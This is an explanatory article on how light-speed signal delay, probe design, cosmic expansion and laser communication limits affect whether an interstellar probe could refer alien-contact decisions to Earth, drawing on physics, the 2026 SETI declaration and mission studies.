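# Signal delay and whether distant probes can leave alien-contact decisions to Earth

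## What does it mean for a probe to refer a contact decision to Earth?

An interstellar probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that travels to another star. If it found living things there, or a society of intelligent beings, someone or something would have to choose how it should act toward them: whether it should approach, signal, help, use local resources or leave. This choice is a *contact decision*. In a *referral*, the probe transmits what it has found to Earth, waits to act, and carries out whatever instruction comes back. This lets humans decide, but it takes time because the question and the answer must each cross the distance between the stars.

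No such probe exists, and nobody has found life beyond Earth. The evidence on referral therefore comes from physics, spacecraft operations much closer to Earth, history, decision theory, and published proposals for missions that may never fly.

### Why the answer takes time

Radio waves, laser beams and visible light are all forms of electromagnetic radiation, which travels through empty space at about 300,000 kilometres a second. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, nothing travels faster. The energy needed to speed up an object with mass grows without limit as the object nears the speed of light, so no courier ship could overtake a radio message. For some moving observers, a faster-than-light signal would also arrive before it was sent, putting an effect before its cause. Stronger transmitters and more sensitive receivers do not make a message arrive sooner.

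A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, 9.46 trillion kilometres, so a distance in light-years is also the number of years a message travelling at light speed takes to cover it one way. According to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, between three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a little over four hours to reach Neptune. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.24 light-years away, and the Andromeda galaxy about 2.5 million.

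The *round-trip delay* is the time a probe's question takes to reach Earth plus the time the answer takes to return. For a probe at rest at distance *d*, it is 2*d*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light, or about eight and a half years at Proxima Centauri. The *deliberation time*, *D*, is the time Earth takes to decide, which depends on its institutions. A probe that refers a decision to Earth therefore waits 2*d*/*c* + *D* in all.

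### Kinds of probe

An answer is useful only if the probe can still act on it, which depends on the probe's design. A *fly-by probe* cannot brake, so it passes through the target system only once. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would cross a region as wide as Neptune's orbit in about three and a half days, and it would be far beyond the system by the time an instruction that took years to travel arrived. A braking probe can go into orbit and stay for as long as its hardware lasts, but it must carry extra mass in the form of fuel or some other means of slowing down.

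A *self-replicating probe* builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on to further stars. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out how a machine could in principle reproduce itself. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) traces the idea from the first mathematical models of such machines, published in 1966, to papers by Tipler in 1980 and by Freitas and Valdes in 1985, which used replication as a way for probes to spread more efficiently through the Galaxy. Replication complicates referral because it increases both the number of probes that might need an answer and their distance from Earth. Copying also uses up local rock, metal and ice, so building a copy in an inhabited system is itself a contact decision.

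The idea of sending a probe to communicate with aliens on its makers' behalf goes back to Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford University. Cocconi and Morrison had just suggested that advanced societies might be beaming radio transmissions at Earth, and Frank Drake was building equipment to listen for them. Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, proposed a messenger probe instead of a beam. According to Time magazine's summary, the probe would orbit a promising star at a distance where a planet could have temperatures fit for life. If it picked up radio signals, it would send them back to advertise its presence. Robert Freitas wrote in *Interstellar Probes* that Bracewell thought sending sophisticated probes might be cheaper than the alternatives if intelligent life is rare. Bracewell later suggested that the probe could pass through a planetary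 system without stopping. According to David Darling's online encyclopedia, such a probe would not need retrorockets, so it could be smaller and much less expensive.

*Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) repeats several reasons why aliens might prefer probes to long-range radio. A probe in the solar system could learn human languages from our broadcasts, talk with Earth in nearly real time, assess whether we are dangerous, and report back to its makers. This would move the signal delay from the link between the two societies to the link between the probe and its makers, but would not remove it.

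Bracewell's probe was an alien machine arriving in our solar system. If humans sent one to another star, and it slowed down and stayed there, it could exchange messages with the local civilization every few minutes but with Earth only once in several years at best. Referring every decision to Earth would give up the fast conversation it was sent to have, but any decision it made itself would mean speaking for humanity without first asking Earth.

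### What a probe might have to decide

The choices vary with what the probe finds. The cases below are illustrations and not forecasts.

| What the probe finds | Contact decisions that follow |
|---|---|
| Microbes, or chemical signs of them | Whether to land and risk leaving Earth microbes behind; whether to take samples; whether to mine ice or metal nearby |
| Larger living things without technology | How closely to observe them; whether to deflect an asteroid that is going to hit their world |
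| A society without radio or spaceflight | Whether to stay out of sight; whether to help during a famine or an epidemic |
| A society with radio or spaceflight | Whether to answer a signal, or send one; whether to reveal where Earth is; what knowledge to hand over; whether to leave on request |
| The remains of a vanished society | Whether to enter, move or sample what is left |

Most of what a probe does is not on this list. Pointing a camera or correcting a course is ordinary spacecraft work, and nobody would suggest referring it to Earth from light-years away. But ordinary work can sometimes amount to a contact decision. A probe that brakes from a high speed has to shed an enormous amount of energy, and a society with good telescopes might see it. The probe's designers would in effect have decided whether to risk detection before they knew whether anyone was there.

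Some writers expect designers to settle more than that. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, an engineering study of the software such missions would need, Hein and Baxter (2018) assume that advanced probes would work within limits their makers choose beforehand. One is planetary protection, which means keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds. Another, for a probe that meets intelligent beings, is a "Prime Directive", the *Star Trek* rule against interfering with other societies.

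### The rule humans have now

No agreed rule covers a probe that meets aliens. The closest is Principle 7 of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026), which applies to astronomers who detect aliens from Earth. Like a referral, it calls for consultation before action. After a confirmed detection, people who work in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) should cooperate with international consultations, held through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to reply and what the reply should contain. Nobody should reply until those consultations have reached an outcome.

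In its press release of 5 June, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) traced the principle to the first version of the declaration, from 1989, and described a reply as a decision that belongs to all of humanity. The wording took some negotiation. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), who led the revision, report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that an October 2024 draft was stricter about replies than the 2010 declaration, and that an August 2025 draft offered a milder alternative. They invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft and received 30 responses. The September 2025 version contained the sentence against replying that the academy later adopted.

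Principle 7 has several gaps as a guide for a probe. It is voluntary. The academy is a non-governmental organisation, and Garrett and colleagues explain that the drafters chose not to have institutions sign the declaration, preferring to treat it as best practice shared by the whole field. The declaration applies only to searches "based on astronomy and related disciplines" and only to intelligent life, so a probe that found microbes would fall outside it. A footnote excludes messages that people send before any detection. Principle 7 itself covers replies but not landing, mining, rescuing or leaving.

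The largest gap here is procedural, because nobody has named a body to make the final decision, chosen a voting rule or set a deadline. The International Academy of Astronautics leaves the details of how to conduct the consultations to a separate agreement, and Garrett and colleagues listed that work among the tasks still to do. The deliberation time *D* therefore has no known value, even for a signal that arrives at a telescope on Earth.

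Waiting for consultation is easier for an astronomer than it would be for a probe. The astronomer is close to the people who must be consulted and light-years from the aliens, who may not know that anyone has heard them. Another year of silence adds little to an exchange that would take decades or centuries anyway. A probe orbiting an inhabited planet would be light-years from the people it must consult and close to aliens who may already be watching it.

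### Two days to Voyager 1 and back

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the most distant machine anyone has operated so far. It reached one light-day from Earth, 25.9 billion kilometres, on 18 November 2026, and NASA (2026) confirmed this when the spacecraft's signal arrived 24 hours later. Sending a command and receiving confirmation that it has worked now takes two days. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) quotes the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, on the effect of this delay: "we can't do anything fast."

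Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth during a fault. Since 14 November it had returned no scientific or engineering data, only a carrier signal, the plain radio wave that normally carries the data. Engineers confirmed the distance from that signal and from calculations of the spacecraft's path. NASA had posted its congratulations on social media the day before the signal arrived, according to ABC News' *NASA's Voyager 1 phones home from an awe-inspiring one light-day away* (2026). It could do so because a coasting spacecraft moves predictably, and a calculation can replace a report when events are predictable. But no calculation on Earth could reveal what had gone wrong on board, and Tangermann (2026), in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, reported on 2 December that engineers were still diagnosing the fault. A similar fault in November 2023 took them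 until June 2024 to repair. Each exchange then took a little under two days, so most of those seven months went on analysis and further exchanges.

An alien society would be much harder to understand than a 1970s computer whose builders left documentation, and it would be much farther away. Proxima Centauri is about 1,550 times as far from Earth as Voyager 1 is now.

Present-day spacecraft handle signal delay mainly by stopping. Hein and Baxter point out that a probe in trouble can put itself into safe mode, where it protects itself and waits for commands, and that a Mars rover will halt or back away when it meets an unexpected obstacle. They say today's probes have some independence but essentially wait for orders from mission control when they meet something new. For a probe at Alpha Centauri, Proxima's star system, they write that waiting for orders "would not be an option" because of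 the light-speed delay.

Hein and Baxter support their argument mostly with engineering tasks: correcting course, making repairs, releasing smaller probes, and making a complicated entry into orbit in a system with two bright stars. Much of this work has a physical deadline. A probe that waited eight years for permission to brake would have left the system long before the answer came. Some contact decisions have no such deadline. A probe in a stable orbit above a world of microbes might wait a century and lose nothing, while one challenged by a spacefaring society might have hours. The argument that waiting for orders fails is convincing for navigation and repair, but their paper does not settle whether it also fails when the question is how to treat the inhabitants.

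## How long would a question and its answer take?

A probe that has stopped near another star waits 2*d*/*c* + *D* for its answer, which is the round-trip delay plus the time Earth spends deliberating. The table below gives only the round-trip delay. The last column shows when the probe would have had to send its question to receive the answer at the end of 2026.

| Where the probe is | Distance from Earth | Round-trip delay | When the question left |
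|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 light-minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | Within the past hour |
| Voyager 1's position | 1 light-day | 2 days | Two days earlier |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.24 light-years | 8.5 years | 2018 |
| A star 100 light-years away | 100 light-years | 200 years | 1826 |
| A star 1,000 light-years away | 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | AD 26 |
| Centre of the Milky Way | 27,000 light-years | 54,000 years | During the last ice age |
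| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | Before there were humans |

Engineers have experience only of the delays in the first two rows. The other rows are arithmetic.

Deliberation lengthens the wait proportionally most for probes at the nearest stars. If Earth took ten years to decide, a probe at Proxima Centauri would wait 18.5 years instead of 8.5, while a probe 1,000 light-years away would wait only half a per cent longer. Ten years may be realistic, since even the revised SETI declaration, which contains only voluntary principles, took about 20 months to get from its October 2024 draft to adoption in June 2026. Better institutions could shorten *D*, but nothing can shorten 2*d*/*c* for a probe that stays where it is.

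### How far away the nearest life might be

Which rows matter depends on where the nearest life is, and nobody knows. The published estimates all extrapolate from Earth, the only inhabited planet anyone has studied.

Westby and Conselice (2020), in *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Intelligent Life*, started with roughly 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. They estimated what fraction are old enough, contain enough heavy elements, and have a rocky planet at a distance where temperatures suit life. They put the fraction with such a planet at 19%, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 39%. Nobody can measure how often life begins on these planets or how often it becomes intelligent, so they assumed that other suitable planets develop as Earth did. They call this assumption "Copernican" because it treats Earth as ordinary.

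They assumed that primitive life appears quickly wherever conditions are suitable and survives as long as its star does. On that assumption, the Galaxy has 24 to 46 billion worlds with life, and the nearest is seven to nine light-years away, or about five to 18 when the error ranges are included. On the central estimates, a probe there would wait roughly 15 to 18 years for an answer from Earth.

Stricter requirements quickly increase that distance. Using a count of only a million stars with Earth-like planets, *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) puts the typical distance between two such planets at around 100 parsecs, or 330 light-years. The round-trip delay would then be about 650 years, even for a question about microbes.

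### How far away the nearest society might be

The estimates for societies vary much more, because a society has to exist at the right time as well as in the right place. Westby and Conselice multiply the number of suitable planets by *L*/*τ′*, where *L* is the average time a society sends out detectable signals and *τ′* is the time during which a society could have appeared. They take 100 years as the minimum for *L* because humans have used radio for about a century.

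They then vary how closely other planets must follow Earth's timetable. In the most lenient case, a society can appear at any time after its star is five billion years old, and the star needs only a tenth of the Sun's share of heavy elements. With *L* at 100 years, the Galaxy then has at least 928 societies, and the nearest is at most 3,320 light-years away. In the strictest case, a society can appear only when its star is between 4.5 and 5.5 billion years old and has at least the Sun's share of heavy elements. The Galaxy then has at least 36 societies, and the nearest is at most 17,000 light-years away. With the error ranges included, this maximum distance ranges from about 1,880 to 50,000 light-years across the two cases.

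The "at most" holds because a longer average lifetime would mean more societies at any one time, and so a nearer neighbour. It also assumes that suitable planets reliably produce societies. If life seldom begins, or seldom becomes intelligent, the nearest society could be farther away than any of these figures, or there might be none.

The distance to the nearest society depends heavily on how long societies last. Westby and Conselice expect it to be 400 to 7,000 light-years if they last 2,000 years on average, and 20 to 300 light-years if they last a million. The 20 is probably too low, because it is close to the result of their formula for a thin disc of stars, which they say works only when societies are more than about 1,000 light-years apart. If the same numbers of societies were spread through a three-dimensional volume, they would be roughly 120 to 350 light-years apart, and a question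 and its answer would take 240 to 700 years.

Scherf and Lammer (2025), in *How common are biological ETIs in the Galaxy?*, set stricter conditions for a planet to host extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI). It needs dry land, some form of tectonics, and an atmosphere of nitrogen and oxygen with a tolerable amount of carbon dioxide. AlphaGalileo's press release about the work, *Planets Without Plate Tectonics and too Little Carbon Dioxide* (2025), explains why. Plate tectonics regulates carbon dioxide, which plants need for photosynthesis. Oxygen must make up at least 18% of the air because, below that level, fires would not burn in the open and nobody could smelt metal.

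Scherf and Lammer find that societies on planets with 10% carbon dioxide in their atmospheres would have to last at least 280,000 years for even one other to exist at the same time as ours. For ten others to exist, societies would have to last more than 10 million years on average. They put the nearest society about 33,000 light-years away, possibly on the far side of the Galaxy, so an exchange with Earth would take about 66,000 years.

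This result is much bleaker mostly because Scherf and Lammer differ from Westby and Conselice on what a planet needs to host a society. Even with the same lifetime of 280,000 years, Westby and Conselice's formula gives about 100,000 to 2.6 million societies in the Galaxy, while Scherf and Lammer find one besides our own. Scherf and Lammer describe their count as a maximum, and Scherf says they could not yet include the odds that life, photosynthesis or many-celled organisms arise.

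The absence of visitors offers another way to estimate the distance between societies. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) estimates that two million single, Sun-like stars old enough to host a society have passed within 100 light-years of Earth in the past two billion years. If every society interested in communicating would have sent a probe here from that distance, and none did, the Galaxy probably has no more than about 10,000 such societies. Westby and Conselice's formula would place 10,000 societies about 1,000 light-years apart. The argument depends on its assumption about what aliens would do, and a probe that came a billion years ago might have left nothing for us to find.

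On most of these estimates, answering a question about how to treat a society would take at least centuries, and more likely thousands of years. A question about microbes might take only a couple of decades, if life starts easily. The first probes people might build would also go only to nearby stars. In *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026), Eubanks, Schneider and colleagues propose using a laser to send a swarm of 3.6-gram probes to Proxima Centauri at a fifth of the speed of light. They calculate that even GJ 887, a star 10.7 light-years away, is too far for such a mission to return data this century. Early missions would therefore face round-trip delays of about 21 years at most. Delays of thousands of years become a practical problem for much later probes, especially self-replicating ones that keep spreading.

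### Both ends have to last

An answer is useless if the probe stops working before it arrives. *Spacetime Contactability in Galactic Civilization Networks* (Tsumura, 2026) studies the same problem for two societies. If each can send and receive for *L* years, they must be less than *cL* apart to hear each other, and less than *cL*/2 apart for a sender to receive a reply, because the message and the reply must both cross the distance within the sender's *L* years.

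This halving can make replies rare even where contact is common. Tsumura supposes that humans have searched the sky completely and found nothing, which would limit how many societies there can be. An average society could then hear up to 5.5 others over its lifetime. But if its signals were detectable as far away as light travels in that lifetime, it would complete fewer than one exchange on average. No real search has been complete, so these figures are only a benchmark.

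The *cL*/2 limit also applies to a probe at rest. Voyager 1 has been working for 49 years. A probe that lasted that long after reaching its target could receive an answer only if it was within about 24 light-years of Earth, and every two years of deliberation would reduce that distance by one light-year.

### A probe that is still moving away

So far the probe has been at rest. If it is still flying away from Earth, the answer has to catch up with it. Suppose the probe is at distance *d* when it sends its question, moves directly away at speed *v*, and receives the answer after a time *t*. The question takes *d*/*c* to reach Earth. If Earth replies at once, the answer travels for the remaining *t* − *d*/*c* and covers a distance of *ct* − *d*. Meanwhile the probe has moved out to *d* + *vt*. The answer arrives when these distances are equal:

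*ct* − *d* = *d* + *vt*

Solving for *t* gives the round-trip delay:

*t* = (2*d*/*c*) / (1 − *v*/*c*)

The correction is tiny at ordinary spacecraft speeds. Voyager 1 is moving at about 61,000 kilometres an hour, which adds only ten seconds to its two-day exchange, ignoring Earth's motion around the Sun. At half the speed of light, the delay is 4*d*/*c*, twice as long as for a probe at rest. At 0.9*c* it is 20*d*/*c*, or ten times as long.

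Deliberation on Earth also adds more than its own length to the wait, because the probe keeps moving away while Earth decides. If the probe sends its question from distance *d* while receding at speed *v*, and Earth deliberates for time *D*, the total wait is (2*d*/*c* + *D*) / (1 − *v*/*c*). For a probe at 0.9*c*, each year of discussion adds ten years to the wait.

These times are measured on Earth. According to special relativity, a clock on the probe runs slow by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At a fifth of the speed of light the difference is small, about five months over 20 years according to Eubanks and colleagues. At 0.9*c* the factor is 0.436, so a delay of 20*d*/*c* on Earth is 8.7*d*/*c* on the probe. The table shows the effect for a probe that sends its question as it passes Proxima Centauri, if Earth replies immediately.

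| Speed of the probe | Delay on Earth's clock | Delay on the probe's clock | Distance from Earth when the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 8.5 years | 8.5 years | 4.2 light-years |
| 0.1*c* | 9.4 years | 9.4 years | 5.2 light-years |
| 0.2*c* | 10.6 years | 10.4 years | 6.4 light-years |
| 0.5*c* | 17 years | 14.7 years | 12.7 light-years |
| 0.9*c* | 85 years | 37 years | 81 light-years |

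A higher speed makes the delay longer, even by the probe's own clock. That clock runs slower, but the extra distance the answer must cover grows more quickly. At 0.99*c*, the delay is 200*d*/*c* by Earth's clocks and 28*d*/*c* by the probe's.

### Why a fly-by probe cannot wait

The last column of that table shows the main problem for a fly-by probe. At 0.2*c*, the probe is more than two light-years beyond Proxima when the answer arrives, and it cannot turn back.

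The encounter is short. Eubanks and colleagues expect the close pass of Proxima b, a rocky planet in the zone where temperatures might suit life, to last less than a minute. Light takes about eight minutes and 20 seconds to travel from the Sun to Earth (Greenwood, 2026, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*), and a probe at 0.2*c* takes about 42 minutes to cover the same distance. Most of the swarm would fly through the system edge-on to reduce damage from gas and dust, then turn to point its main lasers at Earth. The turn takes about 17 minutes, and by the end of it the probes are 0.4 times the Earth–Sun distance beyond Proxima. A few would turn earlier and send some data during the pass, in case the rest did not survive.

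To receive an answer just as it arrived at Proxima, the probe would have to send its question seven years before the encounter, when it was 2.8 light-years from Earth and two-thirds of the way there. It would have little to ask about at that point, because in Eubanks and colleagues' plan, detailed observations of the system begin only about a week before arrival. The answer to a question based on those observations would reach the probe more than a decade after the encounter. Eubanks and colleagues conclude that the swarm must choose what to observe and what to send home without immediate feedback from mission control.

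A second probe could use the answer. If it left Earth eight and a half years after the first and flew at the same speed, it would reach Proxima at the same time as an immediate reply to the first probe's question. Any time Earth spent deliberating would have to be added to the gap between launches. This helps only with decisions that can wait for the second probe, and the first would still have to face its own encounter without an answer.

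### Where an answer can never arrive

Within the Milky Way, an answer sent to a probe at rest will eventually reach its position. Over billions of light-years, the answer may never arrive, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. Light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance.

In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) works out what this means for a civilization that spreads from galaxy to galaxy. He uses comoving distances, which are distances on a map that stretches with the universe. Each galaxy stays roughly in place on this map, while light makes slower and slower progress across it. Even with unlimited time, light leaving today can cover only about 16.6 billion light-years of the map. Olson calls this distance *R*<sub>max</sub> and treats it as a fixed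 total that travel and messages both use up.

Suppose a probe leaves today and travels at speed *v*, written as a fraction of the speed of light. By the time it reaches a galaxy at distance *R*, light could have gone *R*/*v*, so the flight uses up that much of the budget. Each message between that galaxy and home then uses up another *R*. If there is exactly enough left for *n* one-way messages, sent one after another, then

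*R<sub>n</sub>*/*v* + *nR<sub>n</sub>* = *R*<sub>max</sub>

and therefore

*R<sub>n</sub>* = *vR*<sub>max</sub> / (1 + *vn*).

With *n* = 0, this gives the farthest distance the probe can reach, *vR*<sub>max</sub>. With *n* = 1, it gives the farthest distance from which a report can still reach Earth. For a question and its answer, *n* = 2.

Suppose the civilization expands at this speed in every direction. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of its final volume that lies within *R<sub>n</sub>* is 1/(1 + *vn*)³. For a question and an answer, the share is 1/(1 + 2*v*)³.

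| Speed of expansion | Can ask and get an answer | Can report home but get no answer | Cannot even report home | Farthest place that can get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2*c* | 36% | 21% | 42% | 2.4 billion light-years |
| 0.5*c* | 12.5% | 17% | 70% | 4.2 billion light-years |
| Close to *c* | 3.7% | 9% | 87.5% | 5.5 billion light-years |

When a civilization expands faster, a smaller share of its settlements can get an answer, but the number that can does not fall. If it expands at close to the speed of light, the region where settlements can get an answer extends more than twice as far as it does at 0.2*c*. The share falls because the civilization gains even more territory beyond that region.

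The percentages are for a settlement that sends its question as soon as it is founded, with Earth replying as soon as the question arrives. Any delay in asking or replying uses up some of the available time. A settlement near the edge of the answerable region could therefore get an answer to a question sent on arrival but never to a later one.

Nagirner, Jorstad and Dementyev provide a check on the cosmology in *Basic geometric and kinematic features of the Standard Cosmological Model*. They calculate how far away a society can be and still receive a signal that leaves Earth now and send back a reply that reaches us. The limit is half the distance to the horizon beyond which light leaving a galaxy now will never reach us. They put that horizon at 4.84 billion parsecs, so the limit is about 7.9 billion light-years. Olson's budget gives 8.3 billion light-years for the same case, with two messages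 and no flight. The difference comes from slightly different values for the make-up and expansion rate of the universe.

Olson assumes that signals travel at the speed of light and that the standard model of cosmology, including its accelerating expansion, stays at least roughly correct far into the future. He also assumes that the edge of the civilization advances at a constant speed on the comoving map, which he considers a fair approximation if each newly settled galaxy launches probes to its neighbours. He leaves out collisions with other expanding civilizations, although he thinks they may be quite likely. A collision would stop the expansion early in that direction and remove some of the most distant settlements, so a larger share of those that remained could get an answer.

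The limit does not apply within groups of galaxies that gravity holds together, because the expansion of the universe does not pull them apart. The Milky Way and Andromeda are in one such group, the Local Group, so the five-million-year exchange in the first table would remain possible. Outside the Local Group the number of messages is finite, but large for the nearest galaxies. Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 one-way messages with NGC 300, a galaxy six million light-years away, which is enough for about 1,385 questions and answers. With the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million light-years, it could exchange about 70 messages, enough for about 35 questions and answers.

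## Could the messages get through?

A referral needs two readable messages, one in each direction. Signals weaken as they cross space, and nobody has yet sent data from one star to another.

### From transmitter to receiver

A transmitter turns electrical power into a beam of radio waves or laser light. Every beam spreads as it travels, an effect called diffraction. It spreads less if the dish or lens is wider, or if the wavelength is shorter. In *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes*, John Gertz and Geoff Marcy consider a visible laser with a lens one metre wide. Its beam spreads by only about one fifty-thousandth of a degree, but it is 13 million kilometres wide when it reaches Alpha Centauri.

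At twice the distance, the beam covers four times the area, so each square metre receives a quarter of the power. This is the inverse-square law. The receiver collects only the part of the beam that falls on it. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, puts these steps into one equation, which leaves out a numerical factor and any losses along the way:

*P<sub>r</sub>* = *P<sub>t</sub>A<sub>t</sub>A<sub>r</sub>* / (*λ*²*d*²)

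Here *P<sub>r</sub>* is the received power, *P<sub>t</sub>* the transmitted power, *A<sub>t</sub>* and *A<sub>r</sub>* the areas of the transmitter and receiver, *λ* the wavelength and *d* the distance.

Received power falls with the square of the wavelength, so designers prefer lasers to radio. Bailer-Jones compares the two for a 10-watt, one-metre transmitter at Proxima Centauri. A 70-metre dish on Earth would collect one radio photon, the smallest packet of radio energy, about every six minutes, while a 10-metre telescope would collect about two photons a second from an infrared laser.

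The receiver also has to distinguish these photons from the background, which comes mainly from the probe's own star, the night sky and false counts in the detector. A filter that admits only the laser's exact colour removes most of this background. Short pulses also help, because a laser that releases its energy in a billionth of a second or less can briefly outshine the star, according to *The Interstellar Laser Beacons Hypothesis and the Cosmic Lighthouses Project* (2026). The data rate depends on how many signal photons arrive and how many bits each one can carry.

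### A small probe at Alpha Centauri

*A Starshot Communication Downlink* (Parkin, 2020) analyses such a link for Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send small laser-driven sails past Alpha Centauri at a fifth of the speed of light. After the fly-by, the probe uses its whole 4.1-metre sail to direct a 100-watt infrared laser at Earth, where a 30-metre telescope collects the light. The table shows what happens to the photons at each step of the calculation.

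| Stage | Photons per second |
|---|---|
| Leaving the probe | 500 billion billion |
| Collected by the telescope, before other losses | 1,300 |
| After the atmosphere absorbs a fifth | 1,050 |
| After halving the figure as a safety margin | 530 |
| After allowing for the probe's motion, which dims its light | 288 |

The probe sends each pulse in one of 1,024 time slots, so the choice of slot encodes ten bits. Parkin calculates that simple decoding would yield 260 bits a second, with one bit in 1,000 wrong. The theoretical maximum for the same light is about 1,500 bits a second.

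Glare from the star Alpha Centauri A cuts the data rate to between 7 and 22 bits a second on the day after the fly-by. The rate recovers over about four months as the star and the probe move apart in Earth's sky. A probe that stopped to wait for an answer would stay close to its star in the sky, so the telescope would need a coronagraph, a device that blocks the star's light. But an orbiting probe would have more power. *Interstellar communication. I. Maximized data rate for lightweight space-probes* (2017) estimates that it could draw on about a kilowatt of starlight per square metre, which a fly-by probe gets only briefly.

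Parkin acknowledges that his power and sail assumptions are beyond current engineering, and that the available laser power could be as low as 10 milliwatts. In *Technological Challenges in Low-mass Interstellar Probe Communication*, Messerschmitt, Lubin and Morrison (2020) assume a probe at Proxima with about 29 milliwatts and a much smaller transmitter than Parkin's. Even with 59 million small telescopes on Earth, their design returns only one bit of scientific data a second. Daylight and cloud block reception 57% of the time, reducing the average to 0.43 bits a second. Operators on Earth cannot quickly request lost data again, so 83% of what the probe sends is redundant data for reconstructing it.

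At 100 light-years, Parkin's probe would be 23 times as far away and its signal about 520 times weaker. The telescope would receive roughly one photon every two seconds, and the data rate would fall to about half a bit a second. The rate would probably fall further in practice, because the glow of Earth's sky does not weaken with the probe's distance. Collecting as many photons as before would take a telescope nearly 700 metres wide.

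### An alarm or a full record

A short alarm needs far less data than the evidence Earth would want before deciding about contact. The table compares an alarm, an image and a record. The alarm is 1,000 bits, or about 125 letters. The image is a million bits, the lower figure that *Interstellar Mission Communications Low Background Regime* (Lubin, Messerschmitt and Morrison, 2018) gives for a compressed picture. The record is 50 billion bits, roughly what NASA's New Horizons spacecraft sent back after passing Pluto in 2015. The times for 100 light-years assume that the background weakens along with the signal, so they are best cases.

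| Link | Alarm | One image | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkin, Alpha Centauri | 4 seconds | 1 hour | 6 years |
| Messerschmitt and colleagues, Proxima | 39 minutes | 27 days | 3,700 years |
| Parkin, scaled to 100 light-years | 34 minutes | 23 days | 3,200 years |
| Messerschmitt and colleagues, scaled to 100 light-years | 15 days | 41 years | 2 million years |

Sending the alarm adds almost nothing to the wait of 2*d*/*c* + *D*, but sending the record can take far longer than the round trip. Earth could start deliberating as soon as the alarm arrived, so the probe should send its most useful evidence first. Even 50 billion bits may not be enough to understand a society. Gertz and Marcy think a billion bits a second would hardly be enough to send all the key information about Earth.

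Eubanks and colleagues calculate that 270 probes flashing together at Proxima could return 900 bits a second, or about 3.4 gigabytes a year, to a one-square-kilometre receiver. The swarm would gather terabytes, so in their plan software on the probes ranks the data using priorities that humans set largely before launch. It might send likely signs of technology first. People on Earth would judge the case on evidence the software had selected, and a mistake in the selection could take years to discover.

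### Earth's reply

The reply is easier to send, because Earth can build a much larger transmitter than a probe can carry. Eubanks and colleagues suggest reusing the 50-gigawatt laser that would launch the swarm. It would deliver about 8 trillion photons a second to each square metre at Proxima, and about 15 billion at 100 light-years. Nobody has built a laser that powerful, and Bailer-Jones puts the most powerful long-running lasers at about a megawatt. A one-megawatt laser using the same huge optics would still deliver about 300,000 photons a second to each square metre at 100 light-years.

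Some probe designs make little provision for receiving a reply from Earth. Lubin and colleagues expect Earth to transmit to the probe only briefly, while it is still relatively close, for jobs such as correcting its course. A probe built that way could report a discovery but might never receive an instruction about it. In *Swarming Proxima Centauri*, Eubanks, Blase and colleagues (2023) do plan for continuing contact, but each probe would have to leave its protective edge-on position to send or receive a message.

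Earth must also aim at where the probe will be when the message arrives. Alpha Centauri moves across the sky by 3.7 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers see it where it was 4.4 years ago, and a reply takes another 4.4 years to get there, so Earth would have to aim about 32 arcseconds ahead of where the star appears. That offset is far larger than the width of the launch laser's beam, which is 0.0005 arcseconds.

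The probe's own movements are harder to predict. Unless a waiting probe kept to an orbit it had already reported, Earth would have to search for it. Eubanks and colleagues say the laser might need to scan across the swarm's likely positions. Earth could also widen the beam. At 100 light-years, a 50-gigawatt laser with a beam wide enough to cover an orbit the size of Earth's would still deliver about 900,000 photons per second to each square metre.

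### Relays and the Sun's gravity

A chain of relays reduces the power a link needs. If relays divide the distance into *n* equal hops, each hop needs 1/*n*² of the power of a direct link, and all *n* transmitters together need 1/*n*. One relay halfway would halve the total, and nine evenly spaced relays would cut it to a tenth. If each transmitter instead keeps the original power, the data rate can rise by a factor of *n*².

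Gertz and Marcy propose about 420 relays between the Sun and Alpha Centauri, spaced 0.01 light-years apart. Under the inverse-square law, the chain's data rate would be nearly 200,000 times that of a direct link between identical machines. If one relay failed, its neighbours could bypass it and communicate directly at a quarter of the data rate. Building the chain would be an enormous job. After 49 years, Voyager 1 has covered just over a quarter of the distance to the first relay's position. A chain reaching 100 light-years would need 10,000 relays.

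The Sun's gravity could also strengthen the signal. Light passing close to the Sun bends inward, and rays from all around its edge meet along a line that starts about 550 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Hippke (2020), in *Interstellar communication network. II. Deep space nodes with gravitational lensing*, calculates that a one-metre telescope on that line could collect as much light as an ordinary telescope 87 kilometres wide.

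The gain in data is smaller, because the Sun's outer atmosphere adds noise. *Interstellar communication. II. Application to the solar gravitational lens* (2017) finds that a one-metre telescope there would match the data rate of an ordinary one 13 to 75 kilometres wide. If Parkin's link improved in proportion, transmitting the full record from 100 light-years away would take about a week instead of 3,200 years, even using the 13-kilometre figure.

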